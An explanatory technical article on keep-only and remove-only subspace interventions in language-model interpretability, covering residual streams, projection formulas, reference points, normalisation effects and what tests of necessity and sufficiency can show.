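# Keep-only and remove-only subspace interventions: testing whether part of a model's internal state is required for a behaviour

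## Directions and subspaces inside a language model

Keep-only and remove-only subspace interventions are two experiments in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers use them, usually on large language models, when they suspect that a small part of the network's internal state is responsible for a behaviour, such as judging whether an argument is valid. In a keep-only intervention they delete everything except that part and check whether the behaviour remains, while in a remove-only intervention they delete only that part and check whether the behaviour fails. The part is a subspace, in the linear algebra sense, and the meaning of either result depends heavily on how the researchers chose it.

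### The state and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then revises these lists, and finally the unembedding step converts the last list at each position into scores for the possible next tokens. This report calls the list at one layer and one token position a *state*; much of the literature calls it an activation. Its length, d, is the same throughout a given model. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) studies Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 36 layers and d = 4,096. A 100-token prompt produces 3,600 states in that model, each with 4,096 numbers.

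A layer does not replace the state. It computes an update and adds it, and the running total is the *residual stream*. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the formula for one position, which in simplified notation is

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta_{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\text{feed-forward}}$$

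Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the state after layer ℓ, and the feed-forward part computes its update from a state that already includes the attention update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream does no processing of its own. The stream is the sum of the embedding and every earlier layer's output, and what one layer adds stays in it unless a later layer cancels it.

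A study needs to specify exactly which vector counts as the state. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) takes the state immediately after a layer's output is added to the stream and before any final normalisation, a rescaling step. For GPT-NeoX models, however, the standard software returns the last layer's state *after* that rescaling. Someone who trains a classifier on this output and then edits the layer itself is therefore working with two different vectors, and the software gives no error message.

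### Why a direction and not a coordinate

The architecture gives no reason to expect each of the 4,096 numbers to stand for something. Layers read from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and write to it through another matrix, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix to match, and get a model that behaves identically while each coordinate holds a different mixture of the original ones. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the coordinates do have some special significance in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that normalises each coordinate separately.

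*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a variable that lies along a slanted direction, using a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden state is the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, so each hidden number mixes the two inputs, and the output is "true" when the hidden numbers sum to more than 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94). If the first hidden number represented the first input, replacing it with its value from a run on (1, 1), which is 0.60, should change the answer to "true". But the sum is then only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If we undo the rotation before swapping, the swap works, because the first coordinate then equals the first input. Replacing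 part of the state with its value from a run on a different input is called an *interchange intervention*, or activation patching.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite a similar case from larger models. Subtracting the word embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", which suggests a gender direction. They also argue that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. If so, deleting one concept's direction also removes a little of others.

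The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions, does not hold everywhere. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Some models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers used in addition on a spiral. A circle needs two directions, which is one reason to work with subspaces.

### Dot products, subspaces and complements

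To get the *dot product* of two vectors, you multiply their matching entries and add the results. A *direction* is a vector of length 1, and the amount of a state along a direction is the dot product of the two. For example, the amount of the three-number state h = (5, 5, 2) along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 7.

Two directions are *orthogonal*, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. The direction v = (0.8, −0.6, 0) is orthogonal to u, since 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Adding any multiple of v to the state leaves the amount along u at 7.

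A *subspace* consists of all combinations of a few directions. For example, the combinations of u and w = (0, 0, 1) form a plane through the origin, tilted relative to the coordinate axes. The *rank* k of a subspace is its number of independent directions, which is 2 for this plane. Adding the vector (0.6, 0.8, 1) would not raise the rank, because that vector is u plus w. Papers usually record a subspace as a matrix U whose k columns are mutually orthogonal directions, as *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) does. The state's coordinates inside the subspace are its dot products with those columns, which are 7 and 2 for h.

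The *complement* is everything orthogonal to the subspace, which here is the line along v. Every state splits in exactly one way into a part inside the subspace and a part in the complement:

(5, 5, 2) = (4.2, 5.6, 2) + (0.8, −0.6, 0)

In a real model, the subspace is much smaller than its complement. For a rank-2 subspace of Qwen3-8B's 4,096-dimensional state, a remove-only test deletes two dimensions and a keep-only test deletes the other 4,094.

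### How researchers find a subspace

The geometry leaves open which subspace to test. Researchers have several ways of choosing one, and they optimise quite different things.

**Linear probes.** A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's state, such as whether a word is a noun. A linear probe takes the dot product of the state with a learned vector, adds a constant and uses the result to predict the label. With several classes, it has one vector per class. The learned vectors span a subspace, and changing the state in directions orthogonal to that subspace cannot alter the probe's prediction, as Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Null It Out*. Accuracy can depend heavily on how the labels are defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached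 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%.

The **difference of class means** is the average of the states with one label minus the average of the states with the other. It gives the direction along which the two averages are farthest apart. How widely the states scatter around their averages does not affect this direction.

**Principal components** are the directions along which a set of states varies most. The first is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance among those orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Finding them requires no labels, so if the states differ mainly in topic, the top components will tend to follow topic even if the experimenter is studying something else. One remedy is to find the principal components of differences between states. Ravfogel and colleagues describe 2016 work by Bolukbasi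 and others, who subtracted the embeddings of gendered word pairs such as "he" and "she" and used the main directions of those differences as a "gender subspace".

**Iterative nullspace projection (INLP).** Ravfogel and colleagues devised this method because deleting one probe's direction often leaves the same label readable along another. INLP fits a linear probe, deletes its directions, fits a new probe to what is left, and repeats until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label. Each round optimises classification, while the procedure as a whole aims to make the label unreadable by any linear probe. On word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier of gender bias from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. Some of the rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that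 a single deletion based on class means protected gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the rest of the space less.

In **distributed alignment search (DAS)**, Geiger and colleagues start with a hypothesis written as an explicit algorithm with named intermediate variables. They freeze the model's weights and train a rotation of its internal state. The training swaps a block of rotated coordinates between two runs and minimises the mismatch between the model's resulting output and the output the algorithm predicts. In a network that compares two pairs of objects, the best learned rotation gave the predicted output on essentially 100% of swaps, against 60% for the best result of a search over groups of individual neurons. The experimenter has to fix the rank in advance, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studies the Alpaca language model, makes the rank learnable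 too. Because the training targets the model's output directly, some of the effect may come from the search itself.

Kean and Boix-Adsera train a subspace directly to preserve the model's output, without labels or a hypothesis. As the model runs, they keep the part of its state inside a candidate subspace of rank k and replace everything outside it with an average state. They adjust the subspace to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between the next-token probabilities of the intact and reduced models, so the training objective is itself a keep-only test. They repeat this at different ranks to find the smallest one that preserves performance on the task. For judging short logical arguments, they chose a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B and a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B.

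Probes, class means, principal components and INLP find a subspace from the model's internal states without using its output, while DAS and direct training find one by optimising for a target output.

### Readable is not the same as used

In the three-number example, suppose the model's later layers depend only on the amounts along u and w. A probe could still read a variable stored along v perfectly, even though changing the amount along v would have no effect on the output. A probe tests only whether a variable has become linearly readable from the state. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from the claim that later computation relies on the variable to produce the output, though the literature often treats the two claims as one.

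A state can contain information that nothing downstream needs, for ordinary reasons. An early layer may have written it for the next layer to use, and because layers add to the residual stream, it stays there until something cancels it. Or the label a probe predicts may only correlate with a property that the model does use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether probes detect unneeded information in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) by training models on tasks that did or did not require a given grammatical property, such as tense or the number of the subject. Probes performed similarly in both cases.

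A failed probe is not conclusive either. The nonlinear network that recovered gender with 85% accuracy after INLP shows that information can remain when linear probes can't find it. The later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they may still be able to use that information. A failed linear probe is strong evidence that the model can't use the information only when the next step is linear, as in a final classification layer.

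To learn whether the model uses a variable, then, researchers have to change the state and watch the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They ran INLP for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it found, and passed what remained to the word-prediction layer. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Probes could read the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, but deleting those directions left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from deletion. Six properties are few for a correlation, but the result counts against treating a probe's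 score as a measure of importance.

Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at that point in the network. Rozanova and colleagues, in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), doubted that kind of inference because removal barely changed the accuracy of several classifiers, even for features that the task depends on by construction. They instead kept only the directions that INLP had found and deleted the rest. They called this mnestic probing, after the word for "relating to memory", because the state retains only the feature. Mnestic probing is a keep-only intervention. Amnesic probing is its remove-only counterpart, and both can start from the same set of directions.

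## How the two interventions work

A layer's input must contain all d numbers, so an experimenter who deletes part of a state has to replace it. Both interventions take the replacement from a *reference point*, a fixed vector μ that is usually zero or an average state. Keep-only replaces the part of the state outside the subspace with the corresponding part of μ, and remove-only does the same for the part inside the subspace.

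### The two formulas

$$\text{keep-only:}\quad h \;\to\; \mu + UU^\top(h-\mu)$$

$$\text{remove-only:}\quad h \;\to\; \mu + (I-UU^\top)(h-\mu)$$

Here h is the state and μ the reference point, both columns of d numbers. U is the matrix whose k columns are the subspace's directions. These columns are *orthonormal*, meaning they are orthogonal to each other and have length 1. Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying a vector by Uᵀ gives its k amounts along the directions, and multiplying those amounts by U turns them back into a vector of d numbers. UUᵀ therefore returns the part of a vector inside the subspace. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so I − UUᵀ returns the part in the complement.

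Multiplying out the brackets makes it easier to see where each part of the new state comes from:

$$\text{keep-only:}\quad UU^\top h + (I-UU^\top)\mu \qquad\qquad \text{remove-only:}\quad (I-UU^\top)h + UU^\top\mu$$

Kean and Boix-Adsera use this pair of formulas for their logic subspace. They train U for keep-only and reuse it unchanged for remove-only. When μ = 0, remove-only becomes h − UUᵀh, the version many papers use. For example, *H-Probes* (2026) uses it to remove directions that encode the structure of a tree.

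The formulas only work if the columns of U are orthonormal, and probe vectors generally aren't. If a learned vector has length 2 and isn't rescaled, the dot product is twice as large as it should be, and multiplying by the vector doubles it again, so the "deletion" subtracts four times the correct amount. A state with an amount of 2 along that direction ends up at −6 instead of 0. *H-Probes* prevents this with a singular value decomposition, and Kean and Boix-Adsera use a QR decomposition. Both are standard ways to turn a set of vectors into an orthonormal set. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026), a study of robot-control models, stacks its probe vectors as the rows of a matrix W and uses Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W in place of UUᵀ. The inverse corrects for the vectors' lengths and any overlap between them.

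Researchers often standardise each coordinate to the same spread before training the probe, and then have to divide each probe weight by that coordinate's original spread to get a direction in the model's unscaled state. Jiang points out that this division gives extra weight to coordinates that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba model (a recurrent alternative to the transformer) that tracked whether a string had an odd number of 1s, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one. Deleting it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, a result Jiang declines to interpret.

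### A worked example

If the state is h = (2, 1, 2) and the subspace is spanned by the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the amount of h along u is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

With μ = 0, keep-only gives 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Remove-only gives the remainder, (2, 1, 2) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 2).

Now suppose μ is the average state, (1, 0, 2). The difference h − μ is (1, 1, 0), and its amount along u is 1.4. Keep-only adds 1.4u = (0.84, 1.12, 0) to the average. Remove-only adds the rest of the difference, (0.16, −0.12, 0).

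| Reference point | Keep-only | Length | Remove-only | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 2.00 | (0.8, −0.6, 2) | 2.24 |
| (1, 0, 2) | (1.84, 1.12, 2) | 2.94 | (1.16, −0.12, 2) | 2.32 |

The original state has length 3.

The choice of reference can reverse a result. If the rest of the network produces the right answer only when the third number is above 1, keep-only with a zero reference fails, and one would conclude that u is not enough for the behaviour. With the average as reference it succeeds, because the average supplies a 2 in the third place. The first experiment tests whether the model can work with u alone, and the second tests whether it can work with u plus whatever its inputs have in common.

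The choice of reference also affects remove-only. The amount along u falls from 2 to 0 with a zero reference, but only to 0.6 with the average state as the reference, because 0.6 is the average state's amount along u.

### Deleting two dimensions or 4,094

At low rank, keep-only deletes far more than remove-only. If an experimenter applies keep-only at rank 2 to every position of a 100-token prompt at one layer of Qwen3-8B, that layer passes on 200 numbers that depend on the prompt instead of the usual 409,600. All the information the later layers need about the wording, topic and order of the tokens has to fit into those 200 numbers.

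The asymmetry also applies to the reference point, μ. Multiplying out the formulas shows that remove-only uses only the two coordinates of μ inside the subspace, while keep-only uses the 4,094 outside it. A badly chosen reference point can therefore do far more damage in keep-only.

Deleting only a few dimensions can still have a large effect. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) set two of the 4,096 dimensions in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, to zero. Wang measured in-context copying by feeding the model a block of random tokens twice and recording how much better it predicted the second block. Deleting the two dimensions removed 89.5% of that improvement, while deleting a random pair removed 0.2%. The two dimensions clearly affected more than copying, because deleting them also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats, which means the probability the model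 gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 5,400 on a typical token.

The number of dimensions an intervention keeps or removes is therefore a poor guide to how much of the state it changes. Kean and Boix-Adsera found that in Qwen3-8B a single coordinate carries 99.98% of the variance around the average from layer 6 onward, so removing that coordinate would delete almost all the variance. Yet their successful late-layer subspaces overlapped with it no more than expected by chance, which suggests that a coordinate can have large variance without being required for the behaviour.

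A more direct measure is how far the state moves relative to its length, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, where h′ is the edited state. Srivastav (2026) uses it in *Steering the Language Axis* to compare edits of different strengths. In the worked example with a zero reference, keep-only moves the state by 75% of its length and remove-only by 67%. With the average as reference, keep-only is the smaller edit, at 7% compared with 47% for remove-only.

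### Zero, average and optimised references

Zero is the simplest reference point, but a value of zero does not mean "no information" to the model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, quantify this for models that judge statements true or false. They pair each statement with one of the opposite truth value and measure a neuron's activation on both. Their scale assigns +1 to the activation for the original statement, −1 to the activation for its partner, and 0 to the midpoint, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two. Suppose an activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. The midpoint is 2, so setting the activation to zero puts it at −2 on the scale, twice as far from the midpoint as a real false statement. Setting the activation to zero therefore pushes strongly towards "false" instead of simply deleting information. The same arithmetic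 applies to the amount along a direction.

Using an average as the reference avoids the worst of this problem. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on a given input. Replacing the output with zero deletes both parts, while replacing it with the average deletes only the deviation. The study still used zero, because the averages it could practically compute often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. In that study, a large drop in performance counts only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

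The choice of texts to average over also matters. Kean and Boix-Adsera average over all token positions of a neutral set of texts that appears in none of their tasks. If they had averaged over the logic prompts, the reference would have contained whatever those prompts share, including the instruction to answer 1 or 2, and keep-only would have been an easier test.

Li and Janson proposed a third option in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). They start from the observation that replacing a component's value can harm a model in two ways. One is deletion: the model loses information about the input. The other, which they call *spoofing*, is that the replacement misleads the later layers, either because it resembles the value for some other input or because it clashes with the rest of the state. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they search for the constant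 that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x;\,a),\, M(x)\big)$$

M(x) is the intact model's output on input x, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L measures the mismatch between the two, and 𝔼 averages over inputs. In practice, the search for a* starts from the component's average value and improves it by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better than a*, which is by definition the best fixed value. The expected loss of a randomly drawn value is the average of the losses of the constants that might be drawn, so it can't be lower than the loss at a*.

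They tested this on GPT-2 small, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component (an attention head or a feed-forward block), replacing the output with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average. By this measure, most of the damage from using zero or the average came from the replacement value rather than from lost information.

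Those numbers are for whole components, where the replacement goes into one head or block. An optimised reference for a rank-2 keep-only test would have 4,094 free parameters. It could not carry information about the individual input, but it might by itself push the model towards the task, so the test would need a control with the same reference and a different subspace.

Later work has not settled on one reference. The *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes optimal ablation as a baseline but scores methods with values from runs on other inputs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed sets of components across five models and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with averages. But in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), changing the replacement to zero changed which methods were good at finding important components.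 Because a conclusion may depend on the reference, it is sensible to use at least two.

### Length and normalisation

With a zero reference, neither intervention can lengthen a state. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole state (4 + 5 = 9 in the example). An average reference can lengthen a state, because the part it inserts can be longer than the part it replaces. However, an average state tends to be shorter than the states it came from, because their differences partly cancel.

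Length matters because most transformers normalise the state before each attention or feed-forward part uses it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for RMSNorm, the version in Llama, Mistral and Qwen:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

The denominator is proportional to the state's length, and γ is a learned scale for each coordinate. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the d numbers, then divides by their standard deviation. In both, a shorter state means a smaller denominator, which magnifies everything that remains. Ignoring γ, the third number in the example is 1.15 after RMSNorm in the intact model and 1.55 after remove-only with a zero reference, although the intervention itself did not change that coordinate.

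The effect is far larger for keep-only. A randomly drawn plane holds on average 2/4,096 of a state's squared length. If a kept plane holds that share, the state shrinks to about 2% of its length and normalisation then magnifies it about 45 times. At rank 1 with a zero reference, the kept state is a multiple of u, and RMSNorm turns all positive multiples into the same vector, so the next attention part receives only the sign of the amount along u. The size still affects what follows, because the next update is added to the unnormalised stream. As *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) explains, the attention and feed-forward parts receive no information about the stream's length, yet that length determines the relative effect of their updates. In a shortened stream, later layers' updates easily outweigh what was there before.

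Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the shrinkage after replacing the output of one attention head in Pythia-160M. They chose a head that shows the effect well, and looked at the 2% of tokens where it did most to promote the correct next token. The normalisation denominator fell on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 90.66% when they used its output from unrelated text.

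A researcher can check whether rescaling caused a result by recording each denominator in the intact run and reusing it in the edited run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2 small while looking for heads that take over when others are deleted. Freezing the denominators made those heads slightly easier to identify, so rescaling did not cause the result.

### Layer, position and tensor

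The formulas apply to one state at a time, so an experimenter also has to choose which of a model's thousands of states to edit. A paper that doesn't report this choice has not fully specified its test.

The effect of removing a direction can depend on the layer. Srivastav removed a direction that separates Chinese from English in Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, and measured the share of Chinese characters in its answers to Chinese prompts. Removal in the early and middle layers left the share at its usual 0.890, but removal at layer 24 reduced it to 0.176. A test at only a middle layer would have found no effect. Choosing the layer where a probe scores highest doesn't solve this problem, because several layers may tie. Jiang found that, on a bracket-matching task, probes scored 100% at two to four consecutive layers in every architecture. In a four-layer Mamba, the random seed determined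 whether layer 2 or layer 3 was selected. Deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy by 12–14% at one of these layers and had no effect at the other. Jiang's solution is to decide in advance to use the earliest layer whose probe score is within half a point of the best.

If directions are deleted at only one layer, later layers can write them back into the residual stream. Wang prevented this by deleting the plane at the input of every layer and again before the unembedding. This is a stricter test, but editing at so many points also creates many more chances to disrupt other things. The number of layers edited matters even more for keep-only. Kean and Boix-Adsera keep two dimensions at one layer and let the rest of the model run normally, so later layers can again use all 4,096 dimensions. They could not do so if keep-only were applied at every layer.

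If an experimenter edits only the last token position, attention in later layers can retrieve the missing information from the unedited earlier positions. Kean and Boix-Adsera edit every position. Others, including *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), skip the first. The first token's state is often unusual. In Qwen3-8B, it accounts for 56% of the squared size of the two largest coordinates. Li and Janson compute a separate average for each position and leave the first unedited, since its value doesn't depend on the input. When the model generates text, experimenters can edit the states of the prompt, the generated tokens, or both. Srivastav tests all three options.

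**Tensor.** A *tensor* is an array of numbers in the software, and the intervention has to change the same array that the probe learns from. The two can differ in the last layer of the GPT-NeoX models, as described earlier. They can also differ in Mamba, where each block returns two arrays, the block's new output and the stream from before that output was added. The actual state is their sum, so saving only the second array gives the state from one block earlier. Jiang found that this differs from the actual state by 31% of the state's length in the middle of the model and by over 90% at either end. Jiang's code reads and edits the state through a single module, which calculates what the block must return for the sum to equal the edited state.

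### Injection and interchange

*Injection*, or steering, adds a multiple of a direction to the state without deleting anything: h → h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. Suppose two inputs have amounts of 2 and 5 along u. Injecting 3u changes these to 5 and 8, so the inputs are still 3 apart and their complements still differ. Remove-only gives both inputs the same amount along u, while keep-only leaves the amounts at 2 and 5 but makes the complements identical.

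A successful injection therefore shows that a direction can move the behaviour while the rest of the state is there to help. It doesn't show that the direction could support the behaviour alone, which is what keep-only tests. Papers do not always separate the two. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) works with a subspace of rank 4 or less at three layers. It subtracts the subspace throughout a fine-tuning run to test necessity, and for "sufficiency" it adds the leading direction to a model that has had no fine-tuning. The second test is an injection, and the complement stays in place throughout. (Deleting part of a steering vector before injecting it is different again, since the state itself loses nothing.)

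Injection can also take a state far outside its usual range. When Srivastav added the language direction at layer 18, 99.4% of the characters in answers to English prompts were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length. The added vector was five times the average gap between English and Chinese states.

An interchange intervention is closer to remove-only. It can use the same formula, with the fixed reference μ replaced by the state from a run on another input:

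$$h \;\to\; h + UU^\top(h_{\text{other}} - h)$$

If the other state is (1, 3, 0), its amount along u is 3. Swapping that into h = (2, 1, 2) raises the amount from 2 to 3 and gives (2.6, 1.8, 2). Because the inserted value comes from a particular input, the experimenter can predict a particular new answer. For example, if the subspace holds whether a statement is true, swapping in the value from a false statement should make the model answer "false". With remove-only, the experimenter can predict only that performance will drop.

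Mueller and colleagues note a common argument for interchange, that it only sets a component to a value the component would take on some input. The argument is weaker for a subspace than for a whole state. The inserted part and its complement are both real values, but they come from different inputs, and the model may never produce that combination by itself.

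## What "required" means and what each test can show

Researchers use different experiments to decide whether a component is "necessary" or "sufficient" for a behaviour. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026), a set of features is sufficient if activating its direction improves reasoning in the target language. This is an injection, so the rest of the state stays in place. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models make verbs agree with their subjects, calls a component sufficient if changing it has about the same effect as swapping a singular subject for a plural one. That is closer to an interchange intervention. In a keep-only study, "sufficient" means that the behaviour survives when everything else in the state is replaced.

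Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. They found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, and they attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable results.

### Four different claims

Discussions of whether a component is required tend to merge four claims:

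- **Use:** the model uses the component on this input.
- **Need:** the model cannot do the task without the component.
- **Enough:** the component supports the behaviour when the rest of the state is average.
- **Location:** the component is where the model does the computation.

A model can use a component without needing it. If two directions both store the answer and later layers read both, deleting just one of them doesn't change the model's answer. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this *overdetermination*, a term from philosophy, and argues that experiments that delete one component at a time will systematically miss such causes.

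Dependence also isn't transitive, so A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. Mueller illustrates this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder. Similarly, deleting a direction at layer 5 might destroy a feature at layer 10 that the answer depends on, while leaving the answer unchanged. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect on the output rather than infer it from effects on intermediate features.

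A drop in average performance after deleting a component doesn't show that the model needed it on any particular input. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a claim that the output for one specific prompt would have been different with the component deleted. Researchers can make this comparison directly by running the network twice on the same prompt, as long as they specify what stays fixed in the second run. This isn't possible in medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

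Whether a component is "enough" depends on how the rest of the state is replaced. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which studies components of a model's weights, uses a stricter standard than a single replacement. It requires the output to stay the same whenever the important components are kept, whether each of the others is present, absent or partly deleted. The study tests this by deleting random amounts of the unimportant components and by searching for the amounts that do the most harm. An equivalent keep-only test would try many values for the complement instead of one reference point.

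Claims about where a model computes something are the hardest to support. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If we run the model on random words and insert only the neuron's output from "Nobel Peace", the model predicts "Prize" again. The head is still needed, because the neuron produced that output using the "Nobel" that the head had copied.

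Keep-only has the same limitation. When Kean and Boix-Adsera keep only two dimensions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, the earlier layers have already processed the argument normally. A successful keep-only test therefore can't show whether the two dimensions take part in the reasoning or only carry a finished verdict to the output.

Success also does not show that the component is the only one that would work. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, used three methods to derive directions for refusing harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-3B, several distinct directions controlled refusal about equally well. Researchers who tested only one of them could mistake it for "the refusal direction".

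### From a drop in performance to "required"

Suppose that remove-only lowers performance on a task. To conclude that the model needs the deleted component, one has to accept four premises:

1. The intervention deleted what it was supposed to delete.
2. The harm is specific to the behaviour and not general damage.
3. The missing information caused the drop, and not an unnatural state.
4. The model had no substitute available.

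The first premise is easy to satisfy if the claim is about a direction, because the projection formula sets the state's amount along that direction to the reference. It is much harder if the claim is about a *variable*, such as whether a statement is true, because other directions may still carry the variable. This is why Jiang argues that deleting a single direction is not a test of necessity. If a new probe can still read the variable, a drop in performance shows at most that the model needs that direction, and an unchanged score shows very little.

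The second premise fails if the model has stopped working, as Pythia-6.9B largely did when Wang deleted two dimensions. Such a model would fail almost any task, so researchers need to check whether deleting other directions does as much harm and whether the original deletion also harms unrelated tasks.

Researchers can check the third premise, which concerns the replacement value, by trying a different value. When Li and Subramani compared replacement with zero and with the average, their necessity scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 across combinations of model and task. This suggests that comparisons between components don't depend much on which of the two replacements researchers use, but both replacements could still disrupt the model in similar ways.

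Unlike the other problems, a substitute makes the drop in performance too small. If performance falls to chance, nothing took over. If it falls from 95% to 80%, the model can still do most of the task without the component, so "required" is too strong. If performance doesn't fall at all, the model may still have been using the component before the deletion. The number of places edited also matters, because deleting a subspace at every layer may destroy the substitute too.

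Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the layer, positions and kind of input that the researchers tested.

### From preserved performance to "enough"

The keep-only argument starts from a good score instead of a bad one, and it has different premises. One is that no information about the input reached the output by another route, such as unedited token positions. Another is that the reference point neither supplied the answer nor pushed the model towards the task.

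A third premise is that an arbitrary subspace of the same size would have done worse. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which tests whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its answer, rebuilt the state from a chosen set of features and dropped the others. The recovery score averaged 1.05, where 1 corresponds to the answer's original probability. The same number of random features averaged 0.45, with a wide spread (±0.35). Without that comparison, we would credit the chosen features with recovery that random features often achieve too.

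Finally, the subspace must not owe its success to being trained on the keep-only test itself, a problem that needs its own controls.

If the behaviour survives either intervention, damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because a broken model would be unlikely to answer hundreds of different questions correctly. If the behaviour fails, damage may be the cause. This matters most for keep-only, which deletes nearly all of the state. When keep-only fails, the subspace may have contained the necessary information, but the later layers could not process the state that remained.

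### A model with two numbers

A toy model illustrates the two tests under ideal conditions. Its state has two coordinates, a and b, both equal to 1. The reference point is (0, 0) and the subspace is the first coordinate, so keep-only gives (1, 0) and remove-only gives (0, 1).

The rest of the model is a function f that turns the state into a score, which we can call the *readout*. For an edited state h′, the *recovered share* is

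$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{f(h')-f(\mu)}{f(h)-f(\mu)}$$

It is 1 if the edited state scores as well as the original state h, and 0 if the edited state scores no better than the reference μ. All four readouts below score 1 on h and 0 on μ.

| Readout | Keep-only recovers | Remove-only recovers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
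| a × b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the readout is a, both tests show that it depends only on the first coordinate. If it is (a + b)/2, each coordinate contributes half. If it is min(1, a + b), either coordinate is enough to reach the maximum score, so deleting one does not lower the score. If it is a × b, neither coordinate raises the score without the other.

The last two readouts show that a single test can mislead. For a × b, the score is zero under both tests. Someone who ran only the remove-only test might conclude that the first coordinate produces the behaviour on its own, while someone who ran only the keep-only test might conclude that it contributes nothing.

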